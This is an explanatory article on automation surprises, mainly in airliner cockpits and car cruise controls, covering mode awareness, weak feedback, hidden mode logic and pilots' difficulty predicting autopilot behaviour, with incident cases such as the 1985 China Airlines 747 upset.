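# Weak feedback and the difficulty of prediction as explanations of automation surprises

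## What is an automation surprise?

An automation surprise happens when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. The operator is the person who supervises the system and can step in, such as a pilot, a driver, or the user of an AI agent (an AI system that takes several actions on its own to complete a task). The idea comes from research on airline pilots, and most of the detailed evidence is still about them. Researchers have offered two linked explanations. Operators get too little feedback about what the system is doing and will do, and they find its next actions hard to predict.

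*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an automation surprise that Degani experienced in an ordinary car on a highway one rainy night. Traffic was moving at about 40 miles per hour, and he set the cruise control to that speed. Some minutes later the rain stopped, the traffic sped up, and he pressed the accelerator to override the cruise control and drive at 60. After some 10 miles, he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and the car had no indicator to show it. His exit ramp ran downhill, then uphill into a curve that ended at a busy intersection. He lifted his foot to coast, and the car slowed as he had planned until it was just below 40. Then the cruise control cut in with a jolt, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the intersection, which was empty at that late hour.

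Nothing in the car had broken. Cruise controls still work this way. According to *Cruise Control Systems*, Mopar's instructions for drivers, a driver can press the accelerator to pass another car, and the vehicle returns to its set speed when the pedal is released. An automation surprise occurs when equipment behaves differently from what its operator expects, even if it works exactly as its engineers intended. A malfunction, which is a departure from the design, can also surprise an operator, and some cases are hard to classify. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, may lose track of that vehicle on a bend and accelerate. Cadillac warned owners of the *2009 XLR* about this on exit ramps, and Kia's *Limitations of Smart Cruise Control* lists the same behaviour on curves. A limitation that the manufacturer has documented is not quite a fault, but it will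 still surprise a driver who has never read the manual.

### Modes and cockpit equipment

Degani's difficulty was with modes. A mode is a setting in which an automated system follows a particular set of rules. Andre and Degani give the example of a universal remote control that operates a television, a stereo, a video recorder and a cable box. Someone is watching a film on the video recorder when the phone rings. They press "mute" and nothing happens, because the remote is still in video recorder mode and "mute" is a television command. The button's effect depends on the mode, and the remote has no display showing the current mode.

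An airliner has many more modes, spread over several pieces of equipment. The autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a heading or altitude, or follow a path. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight management system is a computer that stores the route and can guide the autopilot along it, from takeoff through landing if the crew wishes.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, explain how pilots use this equipment. For long-term planning, pilots type a sequence of targets into the flight management system and engage two modes, lateral navigation and vertical navigation, which fly the aircraft to each target in turn without further input. When air traffic control wants a quick change, pilots dial a single target, such as a heading or altitude, into a panel and select a simpler mode that captures and holds it. They check the modes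 on the flight mode annunciator, a row of short text labels on the pilot's main display, such as VNAV for vertical navigation and HDG SEL for heading select. It shows both the active modes and the armed ones, which will take over when some condition is met.

Pilots change modes by pressing buttons and turning knobs, but modes also change without a direct command, for instance when the aircraft reaches its target altitude and levels off. Researchers call this an indirect mode change.

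The user of a device with several modes can make a mode error, which means carrying out an intention in a way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Pressing "mute" was a mode error. So was lifting a foot to coast with the cruise control engaged, which Andre and Degani also classify as one. A mode error is an action, and it can occur without a surprise, as when a pilot selects the wrong mode, reads the annunciator and corrects the selection. A surprise can also occur without a mode error. For example, a crew may be surprised when the autopilot changes mode on reaching some limit, even though they did nothing wrong.

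Sarter and Woods point out that the early research on mode errors dealt mostly with word processors and similar devices. These reacted only to what the user did, so the errors were wrong actions. An automated cockpit carries out long sequences of actions by itself, so a pilot who has lost track of the mode can also err by failing to intervene.

### How a surprise unfolds

In a questionnaire, Sarter and Woods asked 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe, among other things, times when the flight management system had surprised them, and 135 replied. The replies are recollections, and the pilots who answered may have had more to tell than those who did not, but the reports are detailed enough to show how a surprise develops.

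In one of them, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. They did not change the cruise altitude in the flight management system. When the aircraft reached the descent point marked on the display, it did not descend, although the autopilot, the autothrottle and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots worked out that the old altitude entry was the reason, they had passed the descent point and their airspeed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. This caused an alert at air traffic control, and the airspeed rose to the maximum limit.

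Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe the same sequence in general terms. It starts with a trigger, which may be a mistaken or missing input, like the altitude entry, or an indirect mode change. The trigger opens a gap between what the operator believes the system will do and what it will actually do on its present settings. Nothing looks wrong at first, and in a highly automated aircraft this can last a long time. The operator discovers the problem when the system behaves unexpectedly, and can begin to recover only then.

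Pilots therefore tend to discover their misunderstanding late. Woods and Sarter report that crews generally notice it when the aircraft flies past the top of its descent or through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays that show the state of the automation. How much this matters depends on the time left. The crew at 29,000 feet had enough time to recover, though the recovery was rough. An Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990 was already on its final approach. In Sarter and Woods's account, the pilot had unknowingly put the aircraft into a descent mode that idled the engines, and the crew found out 10 seconds before impact. Such outcomes are rare. Woods and Sarter say that most breakdowns of this kind have no significant consequences, and they credit the skill of pilots, who work around clumsy equipment.

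People may be startled as well as surprised at the moment of discovery. Aviation writers often use the two words interchangeably, but Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress*, argue for distinguishing them. Startle is an automatic reflex to a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud noise. Facial muscles react after about 14 milliseconds, and the reaction can disrupt simple movements for 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10. Surprise is a response to a mismatch between what a person expected and what they perceive, and it lasts longer if they have to revise their expectations. Startle can occur without surprise, as when someone flinches at a loud bang they knew was coming.

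Surprise without startle matters more for automation. The absence of an event can surprise people but cannot startle them, so the 737 crew had nothing to startle them when the plane flew level past its descent point. Degani, who felt a jolt on a dark ramp, was probably both surprised and startled. Training pilots to keep calm after a fright would help somewhat in his situation but very little in the 737 crew's.

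### Wiener's questions, mode awareness and mental models

In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Wiener (1989) reported a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The 757 was then an advanced aircraft with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced many of the old dials. The pilots were generally enthusiastic but had mixed opinions about how automation affected their workload and errors. About 55% of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that it still surprised them.

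Later researchers often cite Wiener for the questions he heard most on such flight decks. Sarter and Woods's version lists three: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? They added a fourth from their own work with pilots, "how in the world did we get into that mode?"

The questions are about different times. "What is it doing?" is about the present, and the flight mode annunciator answers it at least partly. "What will it do next?" is about the future. The other two are about the past, and to answer them the pilot has to look for an entry someone made earlier or a condition that came true while nobody was watching. The crew with the wrong cruise altitude could easily have read the present state of their equipment, since everything they wanted was engaged. But they were wrong about what it would do next, and they lost airspeed while looking for the earlier cause.

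An operator who can answer these questions has mode awareness, which means knowing which mode the system is in and what it will do in that mode, now and next. Sarter and Woods consider anticipating the system's behaviour as important as tracking it. The aircraft's behaviour changes slowly through much of a flight, so pilots do not need to watch the annunciator continuously and instead look at it when they expect a change. A pilot who does not foresee a mode change is therefore also likely to miss the label that shows it, which Sarter and Woods suspect happened at Bangalore. This link is the main reason for treating weak feedback and poor predictability together.

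Operators anticipate what a system will do by using a mental model, their working beliefs about how it behaves and what makes it change. According to Andre and Degani, predicting a machine's next step requires an accurate model of its states and the transitions between them, a view of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to track its current state. An accurate model is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Degani had forgotten what state his cruise control was in, which is different from misunderstanding the rules it follows.

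Pilots also misunderstand the rules. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which cockpit automation behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the event, and understanding fell as the automation grew more complex. Pilots with more experience of flying or of automation did no better. The pilots gave their explanations at leisure, and they may perform worse in the air. Sarter and Woods found pilots with what they call inert knowledge. These pilots could correctly describe how a mode worked when asked afterwards, but had failed to use that knowledge when the situation called for it.

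Mode awareness is part of situation awareness, which also covers weather, traffic, terrain and everything else a pilot must keep in mind. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. For example, a pilot may read the label VNAV, understand that the flight management system now controls the descent, and project that the aircraft will start down in two minutes. In the missed descent, the crew read the label correctly but were wrong about what the aircraft would do next.

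Sarter and Woods regard "situation awareness" as only a label for several mental activities, including controlling attention and mentally simulating what comes next, and they expect little from attempts to agree on a definition. They also criticise Endsley's test, in which the experimenter stops a flight simulation at random moments, blanks the displays and questions the pilot. Asking about part of the situation hints that it matters, so the test shows what pilots can recall when prompted rather than what they would think of unprompted, as they would have to in a surprise. This objection applies to the measurement and not to Endsley's levels as a description. Most of the surprises described so far went wrong at the level of projection.

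### The three-factor account

Woods and Sarter hold that the potential for automation surprises is greatest when three factors meet:

1. The automated system acts on its own, without an immediately preceding command from the operator.
2. The operator's mental model of how the system works in different situations has gaps.
3. Feedback about the system's present activities and future behaviour is weak.

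The missed descent has all of them. The flight management system was using an entry the crew had made much earlier, and the crew did not realise that this entry could delay the descent. The display showed a descent point and the engaged modes, but it did not indicate that the aircraft would fail to descend at that point despite those modes.

The cruise control incident fits the three factors less completely. The car accelerated some 10 miles after Degani's last command to the system, and it gave him no feedback about the state of the cruise control, but his mental model seems to have been sound. Andre and Degani argue that even a driver with a perfect model could not have told what would happen on that ramp without remembering what had happened earlier, because the switches looked the same either way. The three factors are therefore best read as conditions that together raise the risk of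 a surprise, which can occur without all three.

Woods and Sarter based this claim on a pattern they found across surveys, incident reports, accident investigations and flight simulator sessions, much of it their own work. The evidence is broad, and they found similar patterns among physicians who used computerised equipment in critical care. But such a pattern cannot show how much each factor contributes, or whether the combined effect is worse than the sum of the separate effects. Researchers would have to vary the factors separately to find out.

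This account changes where one looks for a remedy. Woods and Sarter complain that people who review accidents tend to blame either the pilot or the automation, whereas their own list has one factor in the machine, one in the operator and one in what passes between them. They call the result a breakdown in coordination. A manufacturer could therefore make a system more autonomous and more complex without causing more surprises, provided that feedback improved at the same rate. Woods and Sarter want to improve the system's observability, meaning how little mental work it takes to understand the data on display. Adding more data would not by itself achieve this. Any of the 737 crew could already have called up the relevant altitude from their own computer.

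## How does weak feedback hide what an automated system is doing?

The computer on the 737 that flew past its descent point had stored the cause of the trouble, but nothing prompted the pilots to look for it. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) argued that operators lose touch with the work because automatic equipment gives them too little feedback about how it is going. The equipment does its job properly under normal conditions, but when conditions go beyond what it can handle, the operators are poorly placed to help. In the 1980s people often blamed such problems instead on "overautomation", by which they meant that machines had taken over so much of the work that operators had lost touch with it. Norman supported his argument with three aviation incidents, one of which involved no automation.

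### The failing engine

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. In Norman's short account, the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the crew then had too little time to find out what was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) differs from this account in finding that the crew knew about the engine. The flight engineer saw that its gauges did not respond to the throttle, told the captain that it had flamed out, and tried to restart it. But the pilots did not notice how much correction the autopilot was applying to keep the aircraft level.

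When an outer right engine fails, the thrust from the other engines swings the nose to the right and the right wing drops. Boeing taught pilots to counter this mainly with the rudder, which the 747's autopilot could not use. It could only hold the right wing up with movable panels on the wings. As it did so it turned the pilots' control wheels to the left, up to a maximum of 22.9 degrees. The flight recorder captured the correction as it grew:

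| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11:05 | Centred | Level |
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | About 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | About 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | About 20° left | 64° right |

For two and a half minutes most of the captain's instruments looked almost normal. The wings stayed within about 3 degrees of level, and the heading drifted by only 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. He was closely watching the airspeed, which was falling. The only other sign that the situation was getting worse was the position of the control wheel, which he did not regularly check and did not have his hands on.

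Once the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft began to roll to the right. At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster and regain speed. The wheel returned to centre within about four seconds, which removed the correction. Soon afterwards the flight recorder showed it at 59 degrees to the right, the way the aircraft was already rolling. The 747 rolled onto its back and dived into cloud, where the pilots became disoriented and thought their instruments had failed. They regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

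The same sequence can occur wherever an automatic control works against a slowly growing disturbance. The control corrects the disturbance as designed, so the signs that operators use to judge whether anything is wrong stay normal. Once the disturbance exceeds the control's limit, those signs change quickly, and control passes to an operator who had no chance to deal with the problem while it was small. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control.

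The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described part of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In industrial plants, she wrote, automatic control can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control. She also explains why the operator is unprepared. People who control a process by hand keep in mind predictions and decisions about it, and these take time to build up. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas the captain of the 747 took over in an instant.

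Ice can have the same effect as a failing engine. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2001), a policy statement from the US aviation regulator, describes how ice on an aircraft gradually makes the controls less effective. A pilot watching the autopilot may miss this change, which a pilot flying by hand might feel. When the autopilot has no control left to apply, it disengages. The crew then has to fly an aircraft that is out of balance, close to a stall and handling badly.

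### The captain who did not answer

Norman's second case is the crash of an Air New England commuter aircraft near Hyannis, Massachusetts, in June 1979. The captain was flying the approach. The first officer testified that he made several calls during the descent, including "minimums" and "100 feet below", and that the captain acknowledged none of them. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the NTSB could not establish for certain why the crew failed to react to the low approach, but it believed that the captain's physical condition had seriously impaired him. Norman suggests that the captain may already have been dead from a heart attack.

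The captain's silence did not alarm the first officer because the captain rarely answered calls. He also often flew low. He was the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer.

Norman uses the crash as a counterexample. If a pilot can lose track of what is happening while a colleague is flying, one such case is enough to show that automation is not necessary for the problem. Norman's broader conclusion, that the cause is a lack of feedback and not automation, needs more support, because automation might still make missing feedback far more common. The crash could also have another explanation, since the first officer knew that the approach was low and may have hesitated to take the controls from his employer. Norman cites a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the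 ground, and the other crew member took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem. United found both slow recognition and a marked reluctance to take over, so the study does not distinguish between the two explanations either.

The retired airline captain Robert Besco (1990), in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots*, observes that a slow decline in a captain is much harder to detect than sudden illness. He recommends that crews brief one another just before each critical phase of a flight, so they have a standard for judging what happens next. Silence from equipment is likewise informative only if the operator would otherwise have expected a signal. The 747's autopilot gave no warning either with the wheel centred or at 20 degrees of correction, so the pilots could not tell from its silence how much it was correcting.

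### The fuel leak and the talkative colleague

In the third case, which the captain of a three-engined airliner described in a voluntary report dated February 1987, a crew member did speak up. The aircraft was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot was turning the control wheel to keep the aircraft level, but neither pilot noticed. Then the second officer, who was managing the fuel, remarked that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. He did not know why. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window and, while he was away, noticed that the wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft tended to roll. The second officer returned and reported a large leak. By then the fuel imbalance was about 2,000 pounds.

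Norman then asks his readers to imagine a captain who hands control either to the autopilot or to a first officer flying by hand. For the captain, both are a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to turn the wheel further and further would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would start looking for the cause. Woods and Sarter add that a supervisor can often see a colleague making an extra effort and ask about it. The comparison assumes a good crew, whereas the captain at Hyannis gave his colleague no more feedback than an autopilot would have.

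### Why Norman blamed an intermediate level of intelligence

According to Norman, equipment gives so little feedback because it can do its assigned task without giving any. If a company asks an engineer for a device that holds the wings level, a device that does so meets the request, even if it doesn't show how it is doing it. A machine that could handle every situation would need no operator and therefore no feedback, but operators need to know what real equipment is doing because it fails and unexpected things happen.

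Norman thought the automation of the 1980s was capable enough to take over work from people, but not capable enough to handle every abnormality or to keep people informed as a colleague would. He concluded that automation should be either less intelligent or more intelligent.

The NTSB's findings lend some support to the first option. The 747 captain's training recommended disconnecting the autopilot when the engine trouble began. The board thought that if he had done so, he would probably have been more alert to the growing forces, because he would have had to make the corrections himself. But flying by hand takes attention, and he was also supervising the attempt to restart an engine.

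Norman leaned towards the second option. An autopilot would have to monitor its own corrections and detect when they were larger than usual. He thought any competent computer scientist could write such a check for a known case, but the next case would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly, and that was the difficulty. To catch the fuel leak, for instance, the equipment would need to represent that the level in one tank should not fall while the engines are drawing from another. In 1989 nobody knew how to do this in general, or how to alert a crew to such a discrepancy without irritating them.

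Woods (2025), in a presentation on AI agents, warns that more capable software has larger consequences when it misbehaves. Norman's remedy therefore depends on how engineers use the extra intelligence. If they use it only to improve the corrections, the equipment can hide a larger disturbance for longer before it reaches its limit.

### Available data and observable data

Norman concedes that the pilots had the information all along. The control wheels turned in front of both crews, the fuel gauge was working, and the captain at Hyannis answered none of the calls. One could argue from this that the pilots simply failed to pay attention.

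Woods and Sarter answer that data can be available, meaning present in some form somewhere in the cockpit, and still have low observability. Much depends on whether the operator knows when to look. Someone who reviews an accident already knows which item mattered, so it looks obvious. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA. The second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. One informal trial is weak evidence, but he can hardly have missed the wheel because he didn't know about the clue.

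The flight mode annunciator is Woods and Sarter's main example of a display with very low observability. Its labels are in plain view, but when the mode changes, the pilot sees only that one label has replaced another. The pilot must notice the change, remember what the new label stands for, and work out what the aircraft will now do differently. One pilot told the researchers that changes can always sneak in "unless you stare at it", a problem that others have since studied by tracking pilots' eyes. Woods and Sarter propose judging such displays by whether they help people notice things they were not looking for. The annunciator does badly on this test, since pilots consult it mostly when they expect a change. The moving map, which shows the aircraft's position along its route, does much better, because a pilot can see at a glance that something is wrong.

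Woods and Sarter doubt that small improvements to the labels would help much, or that airlines can solve the problem by telling pilots to look harder. The FAA nonetheless suggests a small improvement in *AC 25.1329-1B* (2006), its guidance for autopilot manufacturers. When a mode becomes active, its label should flash or have a box around it for about ten seconds. The FAA also accepts that labels alone may not be clear or compelling enough when pilots are busy, and recommends an alert where missing a change would be dangerous.

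In the 747 case, weak feedback is a good explanation for the first two and a half minutes, when little except the wheel and the airspeed looked unusual. The captain's narrowed attention better explains the final minute. In the last 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled from level to a 64-degree bank. The instrument that shows bank was working, and it was right next to the airspeed indicator. Pilots check it constantly, but the captain was fixed on his airspeed and did not notice the bank on it until he disconnected the autopilot. The NTSB gave his preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also said that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

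### Alarms and graded feedback

An alarm that sounds when some value crosses a threshold could help, but the threshold is hard to choose, as the 747's flight data illustrate. An alarm at the autopilot's limit would have sounded only 15 seconds before the aircraft rolled through level and on to the right, while the crew was busy with the engine. An alarm at 7 degrees would have sounded more than a minute sooner. But an autopilot presumably turns the wheel that far in many ordinary turns and gusts, and pilots tend to start ignoring an alarm that usually signals no problem. Woods and Sarter say that designers often set thresholds too late or too early. Having too many alarms is also a problem. Norman complains that each instrument has its own buzzer or message, and Bainbridge says that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses operators.

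Announcing everything the automation does would avoid having to choose a threshold, but it would not tell pilots much. Woods and Sarter give the example of a sound played whenever the automation adjusts the trim, the setting that keeps an aircraft balanced without steady pressure on the controls. Trim adjustments are routine, so pilots could not tell an easy correction from a desperate one by the sound. It would also distract them in difficult situations, when they have more information to deal with and less attention to spare.

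Woods and Sarter want feedback that becomes stronger in stages. It should signal when the automation is having trouble handling the situation, for example in turbulence, when it is taking extreme action or approaching the end of its range, and when two controllers are competing for the same control surface, as pilots and automation did on the Boeing 737 MAX. On the 747, a quiet indication could have appeared once the wheel had been to the left for a minute and was still moving, followed by a stronger one at 20 degrees. Such a system would have to track how long a correction lasts as well as its size, because a correction for a gust soon ends while one for a dead engine continues.

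Woods and Sarter leave designers to define an extreme correction for each situation and to decide how to show that a system is struggling before it fails. They warn against adding a separate indication for every problem as it comes up, since the crew would then have to sort through all of them. They recommend building prototypes and testing them with crews.

The FAA had proposed earlier alerts of this kind in 1999. Several commenters objected that some of the listed conditions occur in normal flight, so useful alerts would be hard to provide without frequent nuisance alarms. Another feared that crews would depend on the alerts and monitor the aircraft less. The FAA agreed that designers must avoid nuisance alerts, but said that a warning beforehand might have prevented several serious incidents and accidents in which an autopilot had disconnected while the aircraft was badly out of trim or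 in an unusual attitude.

In a passage titled "Bark Before Bite", the 2006 guidance advises manufacturers to consider an alert when the autopilot holds a sustained correction to one side. Possible causes include uneven ice, a fuel imbalance and uneven thrust. The alert should give the crew time to take over by hand before the autopilot disengages. The guidance describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations, and manufacturers may propose others. The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) is the current version.

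An alert of this kind works only if the automation is near a limit. It would not have helped the 737 crew at 29,000 feet, because their autopilot was holding a steady altitude well within its limits.

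## Why is it hard to predict what an automated system will do next?

To avoid being surprised, the 737 crew at 29,000 feet would have had to work out beforehand that the aircraft would stay level when it reached its descent point.

### The parts of a forecast

Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, list what a pilot should understand about every mode: what it controls, such as pitch or thrust; which data it uses, such as the altitude from the captain's radio altimeter; which targets it is pursuing; and what it will do when it reaches a target or fails to. Mauro, in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, calls this knowledge only a framework, which the pilot has to fill with current information at every moment. To forecast what the automation will do, a pilot must therefore:

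1. identify the active and armed modes;
2. find the targets and sensor readings those modes are using;
3. recall the rule for the next change;
4. run that rule forward, to work out when its condition will come true.

Suppose a 737 is cruising at 33,000 feet with a descent stored in its flight management system. Sarter and Woods explain that vertical navigation will begin this descent only if the pilots have also dialled a lower altitude into a window on the autopilot's control panel, a requirement that serves as a safeguard. A crew that expects the aircraft to start down at the descent point on the map could be wrong for several reasons. They may have selected a simpler mode earlier to follow an instruction from air traffic control and forgotten to re-engage vertical navigation. They may have the right mode but believe the window shows 24,000 feet when it still shows 33,000. They may see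 33,000 and not know that it blocks the descent. Or they may know all this and plan to lower the altitude in five minutes, although a shortcut from air traffic control has put them two minutes from the descent point.

The aircraft flies level past the descent point in all four cases, so the surprise looks the same to an observer, but the cases need different remedies. A clearer label might help a crew that is mistaken about the active mode, though it would do little for one that has never learned what the window does.

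Some pilots who answered Sarter and Woods's survey had not realised that the altitude in the window overrides the stored plan. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who found that some pilots wrongly assume vertical navigation always takes its altitude targets from the flight plan. The same researchers counted about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes in a typical airliner.

### Changes that nobody commanded

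People generally operate a machine and then check what it did. Pilots, for example, select a mode and then look at the annunciator. When a mode changes indirectly, they don't have their own action as a cue to check. The change often occurs when a value such as airspeed crosses a threshold, which may be many minutes after their last command.

The indirect change that pilots in the survey mentioned most often was from vertical speed mode to level change mode. In vertical speed mode, the 737's autopilot adjusts the pitch to hold the climb rate the pilot selected, and the airspeed falls if the engines cannot supply enough thrust. According to *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998), the autopilot switches to level change once the airspeed is more than 5 knots below the selected speed and is not recovering. Level change has no climb rate to hold, so it can let the aircraft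 regain speed. The switch protects the aircraft from a stall, but a pilot who does not know the rule sees the climb rate change sharply for no apparent reason.

Vertical navigation makes similar changes between its own modes. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) describes a descent in which the computer is holding the aircraft to a calculated path. If the aircraft gets too fast, typically by 20 knots, the computer switches from its path mode to its speed mode. The mode label then changes, but cockpit displays generally do not show the threshold, so the pilot cannot watch the aircraft approach it.

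An indirect change can also alter the effect of the pilot's next command. In one event that Mauro and colleagues asked airline pilots to explain, an aircraft was climbing and had just begun to capture its assigned altitude when air traffic control assigned a new altitude below it. The pilot dialled in the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing because the autopilot had entered its capture mode and was not responding to new settings. The altitude at which capture begins varies with the aircraft's speed and climb, so pilots cannot memorize a single value. About half of the pilots in the study explained the event correctly.

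### Hidden behaviour

A pilot who looks at the right label at the right time may still be unable to tell what the automation will do next. Sherry, Feary and colleagues call this "hidden behavior" in *Autopilot Tutor*. One label can stand for several behaviours, and one button or wheel can start several, depending on conditions that neither the label nor the control shows.

One example is the wheel that sets an aircraft's vertical speed. Normally, turning it makes the aircraft climb or descend to the assigned altitude at the chosen rate. But if the autopilot has already begun to capture that altitude, turning the wheel cancels the capture and the aircraft flies away from the assigned altitude. The annunciator shows the same two labels, for thrust and vertical speed, whether or not the aircraft will level off at its assigned altitude.

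Vertical navigation hides much more of its behavior. Sherry and colleagues found that pressing its single button during descent and approach starts one of six trajectories, and that the computer switches between them as the situation changes. Some of the six share a label. The software in a typical aircraft chooses its altitude target from 16 possibilities and its speed target from 26. Pilots know the few that come up all the time, but the rest cover unusual cases that a pilot can easily go years without encountering. For instance, if a pilot dials in an altitude below the aircraft during the climb phase of the flight plan, the aircraft levels off immediately. During a descent, it may level off at 10,000 feet to slow down for the 250-knot limit.

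Hidden behaviour can also mislead pilots about the effect of their own actions. When air traffic control asks for a faster descent, some pilots add thrust or extend the airbrakes. If vertical navigation is holding the calculated path, these actions change the aircraft's speed but not how fast it descends.

The 737 that Javaux studied has a misleading label. When vertical navigation levels off at an intermediate altitude set in the window, the vertical label changes to ALT HOLD, the name of a different mode, even though vertical navigation is still engaged. To recognise this, the pilot has to read the neighbouring thrust label and know that FMC SPD appears there only under vertical navigation.

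Weak feedback makes it harder to predict what the system will do next, as well as to see what it is doing now. When a label can stand for several behaviours, the pilot has to remember them and check the conditions to work out which one applies. Sherry and colleagues report that pilots instead follow vertical navigation mainly by watching the aircraft's path and thrust, which helps explain why they discover so late that an expectation was wrong.

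### What pilots could not predict

In Sarter and Woods's 1992 survey, 67% of the 135 pilots who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Time on the aircraft seemed to help. Among pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the type, 79% said the automation still surprised them, compared with about a third of those with more. Pilots with previous experience of a computerised cockpit were also less likely to say so (42% against 72%), although there were only 19 of them.

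The pilots' descriptions are more informative than the ratings. Sarter and Woods sorted them by subject, and these are the groups that bear most directly on prediction:

| What the pilots described | Reports |
|---|---|
| The logic and calculations of vertical navigation | 38 |
| Mode changes that nobody commanded | 28 |
| Switching between vertical navigation and simpler descent modes | 11 |
| Keeping track of which targets were active | 10 |
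| Entries that did not carry over to related pages of the computer | 9 |

In 25 of the 38 reports about vertical navigation's logic, pilots said they could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not always anticipate or understand what it did to follow that path. Another nine reports described a descent that failed to start. In the last row of the table, which is about targets, a pilot lowers the cruise speed during the flight, but the computer keeps the old, higher speed on its descent page. At the descent point, the pilot expects the aircraft to slow down, but it accelerates.

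These counts include only what pilots chose to write down, so they do not show how often each problem occurs per flight. Another 54 reports concerned data entry rather than prediction, mainly because the airline was using three versions of the software that required different formats. But Sherry and colleagues cite other evidence that vertical navigation is a common source of difficulty. In a review of confidential incident reports, 63% of the problems between pilots and automation involved control of the aircraft's vertical path and speed.

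Mauro and colleagues' questionnaire suggests why pilots can explain some automated behaviour much more easily than others. The summary says 19% to 86% of answers were correct, but those figures are head counts in the table, where the percentages run from 21% to 83%. Pilots did best at explaining why an aircraft that approached at a sharp angle turned too late to line up with the runway. A pilot flying by hand at that angle and speed could overshoot in the same way, so they could use their own flying as a model. Pilots did worst on a vertical navigation descent that missed its altitude restrictions, for which only 21% gave consistently acceptable explanations. They needed to know how the flight management system stores data and calculates a path, which they could not learn from flying by hand.

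### How experience simplifies the rules

Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, wanted to explain why highly trained pilots have gaps in their knowledge, and to predict where the gaps would be. He began by writing out the rules for arming, engaging and disengaging four of the 737's vertical modes, which came to 44. He estimated that a pilot would need to remember more than a hundred, perhaps two hundred, for the whole set of modes. No single document contained the rules. In the operations manual, the conditions for one mode were spread over several sections and were sometimes incomplete or wrong. Javaux also had to use a maintenance manual, interview instructors and an engineer, and try things out in a simulator.

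He wrote each rule as a logical statement. For example, vertical speed mode engages if the autopilot is capturing an altitude AND the pilot selects a new altitude AND the new one differs by more than 100 feet. His first measure of difficulty was the average number of conditions a pilot has to check before knowing whether the change will happen. The pilot always checks the first condition, checks the second only if the first is true, and checks the third only if both are true. If each is true half the time, the average is 1 + ½ + ¼ = 1.75. The measure identified three rules that pilots do find troublesome, but it could not be used to predict what mistakes they would make.

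Javaux explained the difficulty of prediction by how pilots remember the system's rules. Pilots rarely see some rules in action, so they remember them only weakly. For example, some pilots did not know that the system switches from vertical speed to level change at low airspeed. Pilots can also forget a condition within a familiar rule if it is true nearly every time they use the rule, because nothing in their experience shows that it matters.

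Pressing the altitude hold button makes an aircraft level off, unless the autopilot is already following the glideslope, the radio beam that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Pilots use the button several times in a normal flight but almost never on the glideslope, so many remember only that pressing it works. Javaux describes pilots on the glideslope pressing it repeatedly without result. Six reports in Sarter and Woods's survey concerned approach modes that would not disengage. In one, air traffic control suddenly asked a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn left. Neither mode they selected would engage, and they eventually turned off the whole automatic flight system.

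Javaux calls this process frequential simplification. He also describes inferential simplification, in which people notice a pattern across several rules and extend it to a case where it does not hold. Both can affect the same rule, as they do in a go-around, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. In several other modes, the autopilot captures the selected altitude as the aircraft approaches it, and pilots assume that go-around mode does the same. With the autopilots coupled for landing, it does so only if the selected altitude was more than 1,000 feet above the aircraft when the go-around began and the stabiliser trim setting suits a single autopilot.

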